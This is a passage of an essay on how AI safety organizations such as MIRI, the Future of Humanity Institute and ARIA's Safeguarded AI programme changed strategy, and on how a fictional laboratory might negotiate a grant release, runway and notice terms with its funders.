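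Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and was also spending more on AI. The funder's priorities may have influenced the charity's, or both may have been reacting to the same rapid progress in AI. The funding fits both explanations equally well. The charity's announcement attributed the change to the evidence about AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay about similar changes among groups that promote effective altruism, describes some of them defending the change by saying that they had always measured their success mainly by career changes into AI and were now just being open about it. The essay gives a reason to doubt that this settles the matter, which is that people may have come for help in deciding what does the most good, and the process of deciding was valuable to them. If the defense is right for 80,000 Hours, its large funders had little to adjust to, while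 a small donor who gave because of its advice on global health had more reason to feel let down.

The Future of Humanity Institute had the least control over its future. Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. It became one of the two university centers whose prestige led MIRI to give up outreach in 2013. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed growing administrative obstacles within the faculty. The university said little except that it had considered how best to organize its research.

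Open Philanthropy had given the institute large grants in earlier years. Once the freeze began, willing donors could do little to help, because the university was the legal recipient of every grant and wouldn't let the institute seek more. The institute couldn't use the money it already had to start new work either, because it couldn't hire people to do it. Some researchers took their work elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun inside the institute, left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit and could then raise money and hire as it liked.

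### What the cases have in common

| Organization | What happened to the old work | Who is known to have paid for the new work |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013 | Sold or moved to another charity | Buyer of the conference, small donors |
| MIRI, 2023 | Shrank inside MIRI | Earlier donors through reserves, then Moskovitz and others |
| CFAR, 2016 | Continued with less direct focus | Partly workshop customers |
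| METR, 2023 | Stayed with the Alignment Research Center | The Audacious Project, among others |
| Elicit, 2023 | Remained with the nonprofit, Ought | Investors |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Older articles stayed online | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2024 | Closed, though some researchers moved | Nobody |

There is no published evidence that a funder formally approved or forbade a change of direction in any of these cases. The leaders announced what they would do, and funders responded later by renewing a grant, matching donations, investing or saying nothing. They may have talked privately beforehand. Executives who depend on one grantmaker for half their budget would be reckless not to, and neither side gains much by publishing what it said.

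Several organizations avoided a dispute over money by separating the old work from the new. MIRI did this in 2013 with its courses and conference, as did the Alignment Research Center and Ought ten years later. Funders could keep paying for the original work, and the new organization looked for people who wanted to fund the new work. This works best when the old work is still worth doing. MIRI couldn't have spun off its 2017 research program in 2020, because its own leaders no longer believed in it and few donors would have paid strangers to continue it.

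When old and new work shared one budget, money that nobody could withdraw made the largest difference. MIRI's 2021 gifts paid for two years of searching and much of its turn to policy, regardless of what its donors came to think. CFAR had no comparable reserve, so it kept selling workshops. The Future of Humanity Institute's savings did not keep it open any longer, because they were held by its host, which had decided to close it.

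### The organizations missing from the sample

These organizations are easy to study because nearly all of them survived or were famous enough for people to record how they ended. A group of four researchers who lost faith in their plan, asked their only funder for patience and closed three months later probably left a short farewell post at most. The lack of records on such groups distorts any lesson drawn from the better-documented ones.

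Suppose 40 small research groups lose faith in their plans. Ten have two years of savings, 30 have six months, and finding donors for a new plan takes about a year. Eight of the ten groups with two years of savings change plans successfully, as do six of the other 30. The remaining 26 close or carry on with work they no longer believe in. Only 35% of the groups find the donors they need, but someone who studies only the 14 that changed will conclude that groups always find donors. Having two years of savings raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, but it will seem only mildly useful because six of the 14 managed with less.

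The findings also depend on when an organization is studied. On Christmas Eve 2025, two years after MIRI changed its strategy, donors had given 12% of what it had asked them for. By the following April, it had more money than it had held in years, because of one week of small donations and gifts from two very wealthy people, either of whom might have given the money to someone else.

The accounts are also biased toward success. MIRI wrote most of its own history in posts requesting donations or thanking donors, and its employees chose which figures to include. The 2020 admission of failure is more credible than most of the rest because it could only have made fundraising harder. Open Philanthropy's frank 2016 review is also unusual, since funders rarely publish their doubts about an organization they have decided to support.

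Organizations that never announced a change are the hardest cases to find. A research group may have realized that its method was failing, guessed that its main donor wouldn't pay for anything else, and renewed the old grant. Its published reports would show steady work on the same plan.

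## How does a negotiation over a change of strategy go?

If a research group renews an old grant because it assumes the donor would refuse a new plan, it never learns whether the donor would have agreed. Asking is also risky, because the group has to admit that its plan is failing before it knows how the donor will react. It can reduce that risk by preparing before it contacts anyone.

Suppose the fictional laboratory has grown since it received its interpretability grant. It now spends $4 million a year and holds $5 million, including $1.5 million that a foundation restricted to interpretability. Its leaders want to move the whole organization into policy.

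### Before the first call

The laboratory should start by writing down what it has learned, in enough detail for the foundation to disagree. For example, it could write, "We expected our tools to find most of the flaws we planted in 30 test models. They found four, and two other teams report similar results." "The field has changed" would be too vague. The laboratory should also say what evidence would lead it to return to interpretability.

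David Dalrymple gave a good explanation of this kind when he changed the strategy of Safeguarded AI, the program he directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he had planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI capabilities, but came to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of them anyway. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR were consistent with this. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models, which makes it harder to dismiss the change as an overreaction to one surprising result.

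Next, the laboratory sorts its money by how freely it can spend it. It can spend $3.5 million on policy now, and it needs permission to do the same with the other $1.5 million. It should not count pledges, unearned milestone payments or anything a donor has only said they intend to give. It should also check what it has already signed, because Coefficient Giving counts money as committed once a contract or purchase order exists, even if the grantee hasn't paid the bill. If the laboratory has ordered $200,000 of computing for interpretability, releasing that part of the grant won't make the money available for policy.

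The organization should then tell its board before any funder, because the board has to back the change. Next, it should call the program officer at the foundation who recommended the grant, then send a written request to someone who can sign a release. The interpretability researchers need to know within days, because the foundation will probably ask whether they would stay to finish the work.

If the laboratory seeks an offer from a second funder before telling the foundation, so that a refusal would be less frightening, the foundation may hear the news from someone else, because AI safety has few grantmakers and many of them know each other. The foundation may then reasonably wonder what else the laboratory hasn't told it. The laboratory can avoid most of this problem by calling both on the same day.

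### What a refusal would cost

The laboratory spends $4 million a year. If the foundation agrees to release the grant, the laboratory has $5 million for its new plan, enough for 15 months. If the foundation refuses, the laboratory has $3.5 million, enough for 10.5 months.

The difference matters because new money is slow to arrive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that its main grant rounds take six to eight months. Charities then typically receive the money within about 20 business days, but if it comes through a donor advised fund, the sponsor's checks on the charity can add one to three months. A slow round could therefore take a year from start to payment. If the laboratory reserves $1 million to pay its staff during a possible closure, it can search for money for 12 months with the release and 7.5 months without it. The release would give it just enough time to wait for the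 slowest round, while without it the laboratory might have to start closing before the fund announced its decisions.

The fund's expedited Speculation Grants would help, since most recipients get them within a month of approval. But the laboratory couldn't plan its whole budget around one.

If the funder refuses, the laboratory can still spend the $1.5 million on interpretability. Suppose the interpretability team costs $1.2 million a year. The restricted grant could pay for it for 15 months, and the unrestricted money would cover the laboratory's other $2.8 million a year for the same period. The laboratory would last as long as it would with a release, but 30% of its spending would go to work its leaders no longer believe in. A refusal therefore either shortens the laboratory's funding by 4.5 months or, if the researchers are willing to stay, takes nearly a third of the budget from the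 new program.

Delay also reduces the money left to release. If the laboratory keeps charging $100,000 a month to the grant while it waits, as it should, only $1 million will be left after five months, so a foundation that takes that long to approve the request has in effect refused a third of it.

### How reserves, other funders and renewals shift the bargain

The table shows the laboratory's runway for the new plan in four situations. In each, the foundation has restricted the same $1.5 million.

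| Situation | Foundation refuses | Foundation agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Holds $5 million | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| Holds $10 million | 25.5 months | 30 months |
| Holds $5 million, and a second funder gives $1 million a year for policy | 14 months | 20 months |
| Holds $5 million, and the foundation is also deciding on a $2 million renewal | 10.5 months if it refuses both | 21 months if it agrees to both |

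With $10 million, the laboratory still loses 4.5 months if the funder refuses, but it has two years to find other money. It can announce its new strategy, ask for the release and accept either answer. MIRI was in roughly this position when it turned to policy, with about three years of spending in reserve.

With the second funder's $1 million a year, the laboratory is almost as well off after a refusal as it would have been with consent but without that money. But the release is now worth six months instead of 4.5, because the second funder covers part of the costs and each released dollar lasts longer. The laboratory should therefore still ask for the release, even though it needs it less.

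In the last row, the renewal by itself is worth six months, more than the release. If the foundation will agree to only one, the laboratory should take the renewal, as long as it can spend that money on policy. When the renewal is only a few weeks away, the foundation has more power, because it can respond almost immediately to news it dislikes. The request is also easier to handle then, because the program officer has to review the laboratory's plans anyway.

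The laboratory's leaders should tell the foundation about the change before it signs the renewal. If they waited, the foundation could fairly call that deceit, and internal messages about the timing would look terrible in a lawsuit, as Greg Brockman's private notes did in Musk's case against OpenAI.

### What each side wants and can threaten

The foundation wants the research it paid for, or something else that serves the same purpose. It may fear that the laboratory's leaders have misread an early result or are just tired of the work. It may also fear setting a precedent, since any team with disappointing first results could ask for the same treatment. The program officer also has to explain the release to a committee or a donor who agreed to pay for interpretability.

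The foundation can refuse the release, ask for unspent money back if the agreement allows it, and decline to renew. The laboratory has reason to take the threat of refusal seriously, because the foundation may lose little by refusing. If the laboratory stops the research and returns the money, the foundation can give it to another interpretability team.

The laboratory wants time and continued goodwill. It fears losing the renewal as well as the release if it admits failure. Its threats are weak, and some would hurt it more than the foundation. It could have people who no longer believe in the research finish it, but that would waste their time and the foundation's money. It could complain in public, but that might alarm its other donors. Its most credible alternative is to return the grant politely, which puts mild pressure on a program officer who is short of time and would have to find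 another use for $1.5 million.

Both sides can usually do better than a flat yes or no. For example, the foundation could release $1 million if the laboratory spends the other $500,000 on finishing its current experiments and publishing a candid account of why the tools failed. The laboratory would have enough money for 13.5 months of policy work. The foundation would get a result that other teams could use, and it could tell the next disappointed grantee that it must also finish and publish to get a release. This is probably the best deal available if the experiments are close to done. If they need another year, spending the $500,000 on them would mostly delay the change of strategy.

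### Four things to ask for

The laboratory can ask for any of these, or a combination:

- **A release** lets it spend the money on something else. The laboratory needs one to move into policy.
- **A new budget** moves money between costs within the same purpose. It would suit a switch from one interpretability method to another.
- **An extension** gives it more time to spend the money on the original work. This is useful if the laboratory wants to finish the experiments with a smaller team.
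- **A final grant** is a last payment from a funder that doesn't want to support the new plan. An unrestricted $1 million would give the laboratory three more months to find funders who do.

Funders have different procedures for these requests. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large US foundation, wants a rationale for any substantive change to a project. A revised budget must come with an itemized comparison against the old one and a written justification. Carnegie won't consider an extension while the grantee's reports are overdue.

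Small budget changes may not need a request. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Budget Modification Policy*, a sample for foundations to adapt, lets a grantee change any budget line by up to 20% without asking. If the laboratory had $600,000 for salaries, it could move $120,000 of that to computing. The money would still have to serve the grant's purpose, so the laboratory couldn't use the policy to hire a lobbyist.

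### What AI safety funders' rules allow

Coefficient Giving matters most because it supplies more of the field's money than any other funder. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells grantees to raise significant program changes with their program officer and copy in the grants team. If the officer approves, Coefficient may need to amend the grant documents. Grantees should request extensions at least a month before the grant ends. Grantees with unused restricted money at the end of the project have to return it or ask for an extension, but grantees with general support don't.

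These rules leave nearly everything to the program officer, with no test for approving a change and no deadline for an answer. That may help a grantee who has a good relationship with the officer, but it gives other grantees little basis for contesting a decision. Grantees may also receive reporting forms from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds one of the donor advised funds Coefficient uses. Coefficient advises them to spend minimal time on these reports because it typically never sees them and doesn't use them in renewal decisions. If a grantee explains a change of plan only in such a report, Coefficient probably won't learn of it.

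The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much less involved after it has recommended a grant. Whoever pays the money sets any reporting rules, and the Fund generally "does not track grantee activity after a grant". Many of its recommendations are for general support, such as the $505,000 for the AI Futures Project in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. A grantee with general support can change its plan within its mission without asking anybody. The new plan is judged when the grantee applies again. The Fund changes its recommenders each round and warns that past funding is no guarantee of more. The new recommenders may like the new plan better than the old ones would have, but the grantee can't ask their opinion beforehand.

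Companies get stricter terms. Their grants come from a related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, whose template letter, *Grant Funding Award*, limits the money to a stated purpose unless the recipient gets written consent. If the laboratory became a company, as Ought did with Elicit, the same group of funders could gain a veto over using the money for another purpose.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported AI safety projects since 2017, often with small grants to individuals, has closed. Its grantees who want to do something new will mostly have to apply elsewhere. One option is the fund's successor. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the successor's money as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure."

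When the fund closed, it had to decide what its own donors would want, much as a grantee does. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers believed that donors had trusted them personally to choose grants, so they kept control of about $2.8 million to spend on existing applications and similar projects, and gave about $0.9 million to the successor, which has a new team and concentrates on AI. Keeping the $2.8 million follows closely from their reasoning, but the transfer is harder to reconcile with it because donors had no chance to judge the new team, though the two funds overlap a lot. One reader also pointed out that managers in such a small field will inevitably give money to friends and former colleagues.

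The UK government's terms are much tighter. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the Alignment Project. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* covers the projects that the department pays for directly. Recipients "may not make any changes to the Funded Activities" without a variation signed by both sides, and DSIT can attach any extra conditions it likes before it agrees. DSIT itself can change the work or the amount of money by giving reasonable written notice.

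The same agreement limits how much a second funder can help. A recipient must tell DSIT about money from anyone else toward the same project, and can't accept it if DSIT objects. The recipient also can't use the grant for lobbying, though it can respond to relevant public consultations and give evidence to parliamentary committees.

Grantees of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project have little money to negotiate over. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a report on milestones, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. So a recipient that loses faith in the project can leave within about six weeks, usually with nothing to return, but will have no grant money for its next project. The institute doesn't expect to run a similar program in 2026.

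ARIA's terms are a little more balanced than DSIT's. Under ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a grantee needs ARIA's prior written agreement to change its project. ARIA also needs the grantee's agreement to make changes, but the grantee can't withhold it unreasonably. Either side can end the grant with 60 days' notice. If ARIA ends it, ARIA pays the costs that the grantee can't avoid, up to the total value of the grant, whereas DSIT accepts no responsibility for such costs.

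| Funder | Can the grantee change the funded work? | How the grant can end early |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | With the program officer's approval, and sometimes a formal amendment | Grantee returns unused restricted money |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, charities | Usually yes, because most grants are general support | Depends on whoever paid the grant |
| Survival and Flourishing Corp, companies | Only with written consent | No term in the template |
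| DSIT | Only through a signed variation | Either side, 30 working days |
| ARIA | Only with prior written agreement | Either side, 60 days |

These rules don't bind a funder that changes its mind before signing a grant. ARIA had planned to give one organization an £18 million grant for the specialized AI work that Dalrymple dropped, with applications due on October 1, 2025 (ARIA, 2025). It had already paid several teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. When Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, the chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed during a call. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part of the program as canceled.

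ARIA was probably right to stop, and stopping quickly saved other applicants some work. But an ARIA grantee that wanted to stop its own project would have had to ask permission or give 60 days' notice.

### How foundations loosened their terms in 2020 and 2025

Funders can relax their terms quickly when they want to. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Council on Foundations published a pledge to loosen or remove restrictions on existing grants, make new grants as unrestricted as possible and ask for fewer reports. About 800 foundations eventually signed it.

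It's unclear how many of the signatories released existing grants, or for how long. Signing didn't commit a foundation to any particular amount or period, so a signature is weak evidence that any grantee got a release. The evidence on new grants is better. Devex's *Trust-based giving won't relieve all nonprofit challenges, per report* describes research by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which found that a spike in more flexible giving had helped stabilize many nonprofits' finances, though they still struggled to keep staff and pay them fairly. The pandemic can't explain all of the change, because the rise in unrestricted giving that Walsh measured covers 2016 to 2022. Foundations also didn't simply return to their earlier practices when the emergency ended.

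In 2025 cuts to US government funding gave them another test. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed nonprofits and foundations that fall for Center for Effective Philanthropy's *A Sector in Crisis*. The main findings appear in NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofits Say Foundation Funding Didn’t Meet Expectations in 2025, New Data Shows*:

- nearly two-thirds of foundations made emergency or rapid-response grants
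- more than four in ten increased unrestricted support
- more than a quarter expanded multiyear funding
- nearly 30% paid out more than they had planned, by a median of two percentage points

If a foundation with $100 million raised its planned payout from 5% to 7%, it would pay out $7 million instead of $5 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that 38% of foundation leaders said they had made more unrestricted or multiyear grants in the previous year.

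Foundations' response was still smaller than the need. Nearly 70% of nonprofits had lost money from at least one source, and only about 40% of foundation leaders thought their peers were doing enough. One leader said their foundation's board had decided not to replace lost federal money, because it didn't see that as philanthropy's role.

These figures count foundations that acted, while the pledge counts foundations that promised to, so they can't show whether 2025 was more or less generous than 2020. They also mostly concern new money, which doesn't help a laboratory that needs to change an existing grant. But through 2025, the Pittsburgh Foundation's grantees could ask to change the purpose of a grant, receive the second payment of a multiyear grant early, or take longer to finish. An AI safety funder could copy this by emailing grantees once a year to ask whether their plans still made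 sense. The email would be worth sending even if the funder turned down half the requests, because grantees would no longer have to guess whether asking was safe.

I am cautious about applying either episode to the laboratory. In 2020 and 2025, something outside the grantees' control upset thousands of plans at once, so program officers did not have to question whether a grantee such as a theater had misjudged its situation. The laboratory is the only one asking, and it is asking because of its own results, which the foundation may think it has misread.

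### Terms that settle the matter in advance

The foundation and the laboratory could avoid much of this negotiation by agreeing at the start what happens if the plan changes.

The simplest way to allow for a change of strategy is general support over several years. If the foundation had given the laboratory $1 million a year for three years, the leaders could have moved into policy without asking. But if they did so after six months, the foundation would still have to spend $2.5 million on a plan it had never reviewed and might think harmful. Limiting the money to AI safety work would rule out the worst surprises, but it wouldn't protect a foundation that thinks the laboratory is bad at policy. General support therefore suits a funder that is choosing people more than a plan, and a funder with doubts about the leaders' judgment shouldn't give it for three years.

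A named review date is a smaller concession. The grant stays restricted, but after 12 months both sides meet and either can propose a new purpose. But if bad news is equally likely at any time in the year, the laboratory will wait six months on average before it can act. A $1.5 million grant spread over two years pays out $62,500 a month, so $375,000 would go into a failing plan during the average wait. Quarterly reviews would cut that to about $94,000 but take more of everyone's time. DSIT's agreement provides for monthly reviews, which is a lot to ask of a small team trying to prove theorems. A yearly date works well if the laboratory can also ask for an early meeting.

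The two sides could also agree in advance on what evidence would permit a change. A clause might read, "If the laboratory's tools find fewer than half of the planted flaws by June 2028, it may spend the remaining money on any other AI safety work." The laboratory would then have less reason to hide a poor result. But people rarely foresee which discovery will matter. The tools might pass the test just as a new kind of AI model makes them obsolete, and the foundation could then argue that failing the test was the only acceptable reason to change. The clause should therefore state that the laboratory can still ask for a release on other grounds. If the laboratory runs the test itself, leaders who are already bored with the work could make failure more likely, so an outside team could run it instead.

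For those other requests, the laboratory could ask the foundation to promise not to unreasonably withhold or delay its agreement, as ARIA requires of its grantees. Foundations may resist because people can argue over what counts as "unreasonable", and a laboratory would hardly ever sue to enforce the promise. The promise would still be somewhat useful, because a program officer who refused a request would have to give a reason.

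Notice periods protect the laboratory from a sudden loss of money, and they work best if the laboratory must also give notice before it drops the research. The same period protects the laboratory less than the foundation, though. If the foundation supplies half of the $4 million budget, 60 days' notice is worth about $330,000, or one month of the laboratory's spending. Finding a replacement funder could take most of a year, whereas the foundation loses one project among many.

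Requiring the foundation to give longer notice would correct this. Six months' notice would be worth $1 million, enough to run the whole laboratory for three months. The foundation could fairly object that it would be paying people after losing confidence in their work. It can limit this problem by letting the laboratory spend the notice money on finishing experiments, finding other funders or helping staff find new jobs, and by keeping the right to stop at once if someone has misused the grant.
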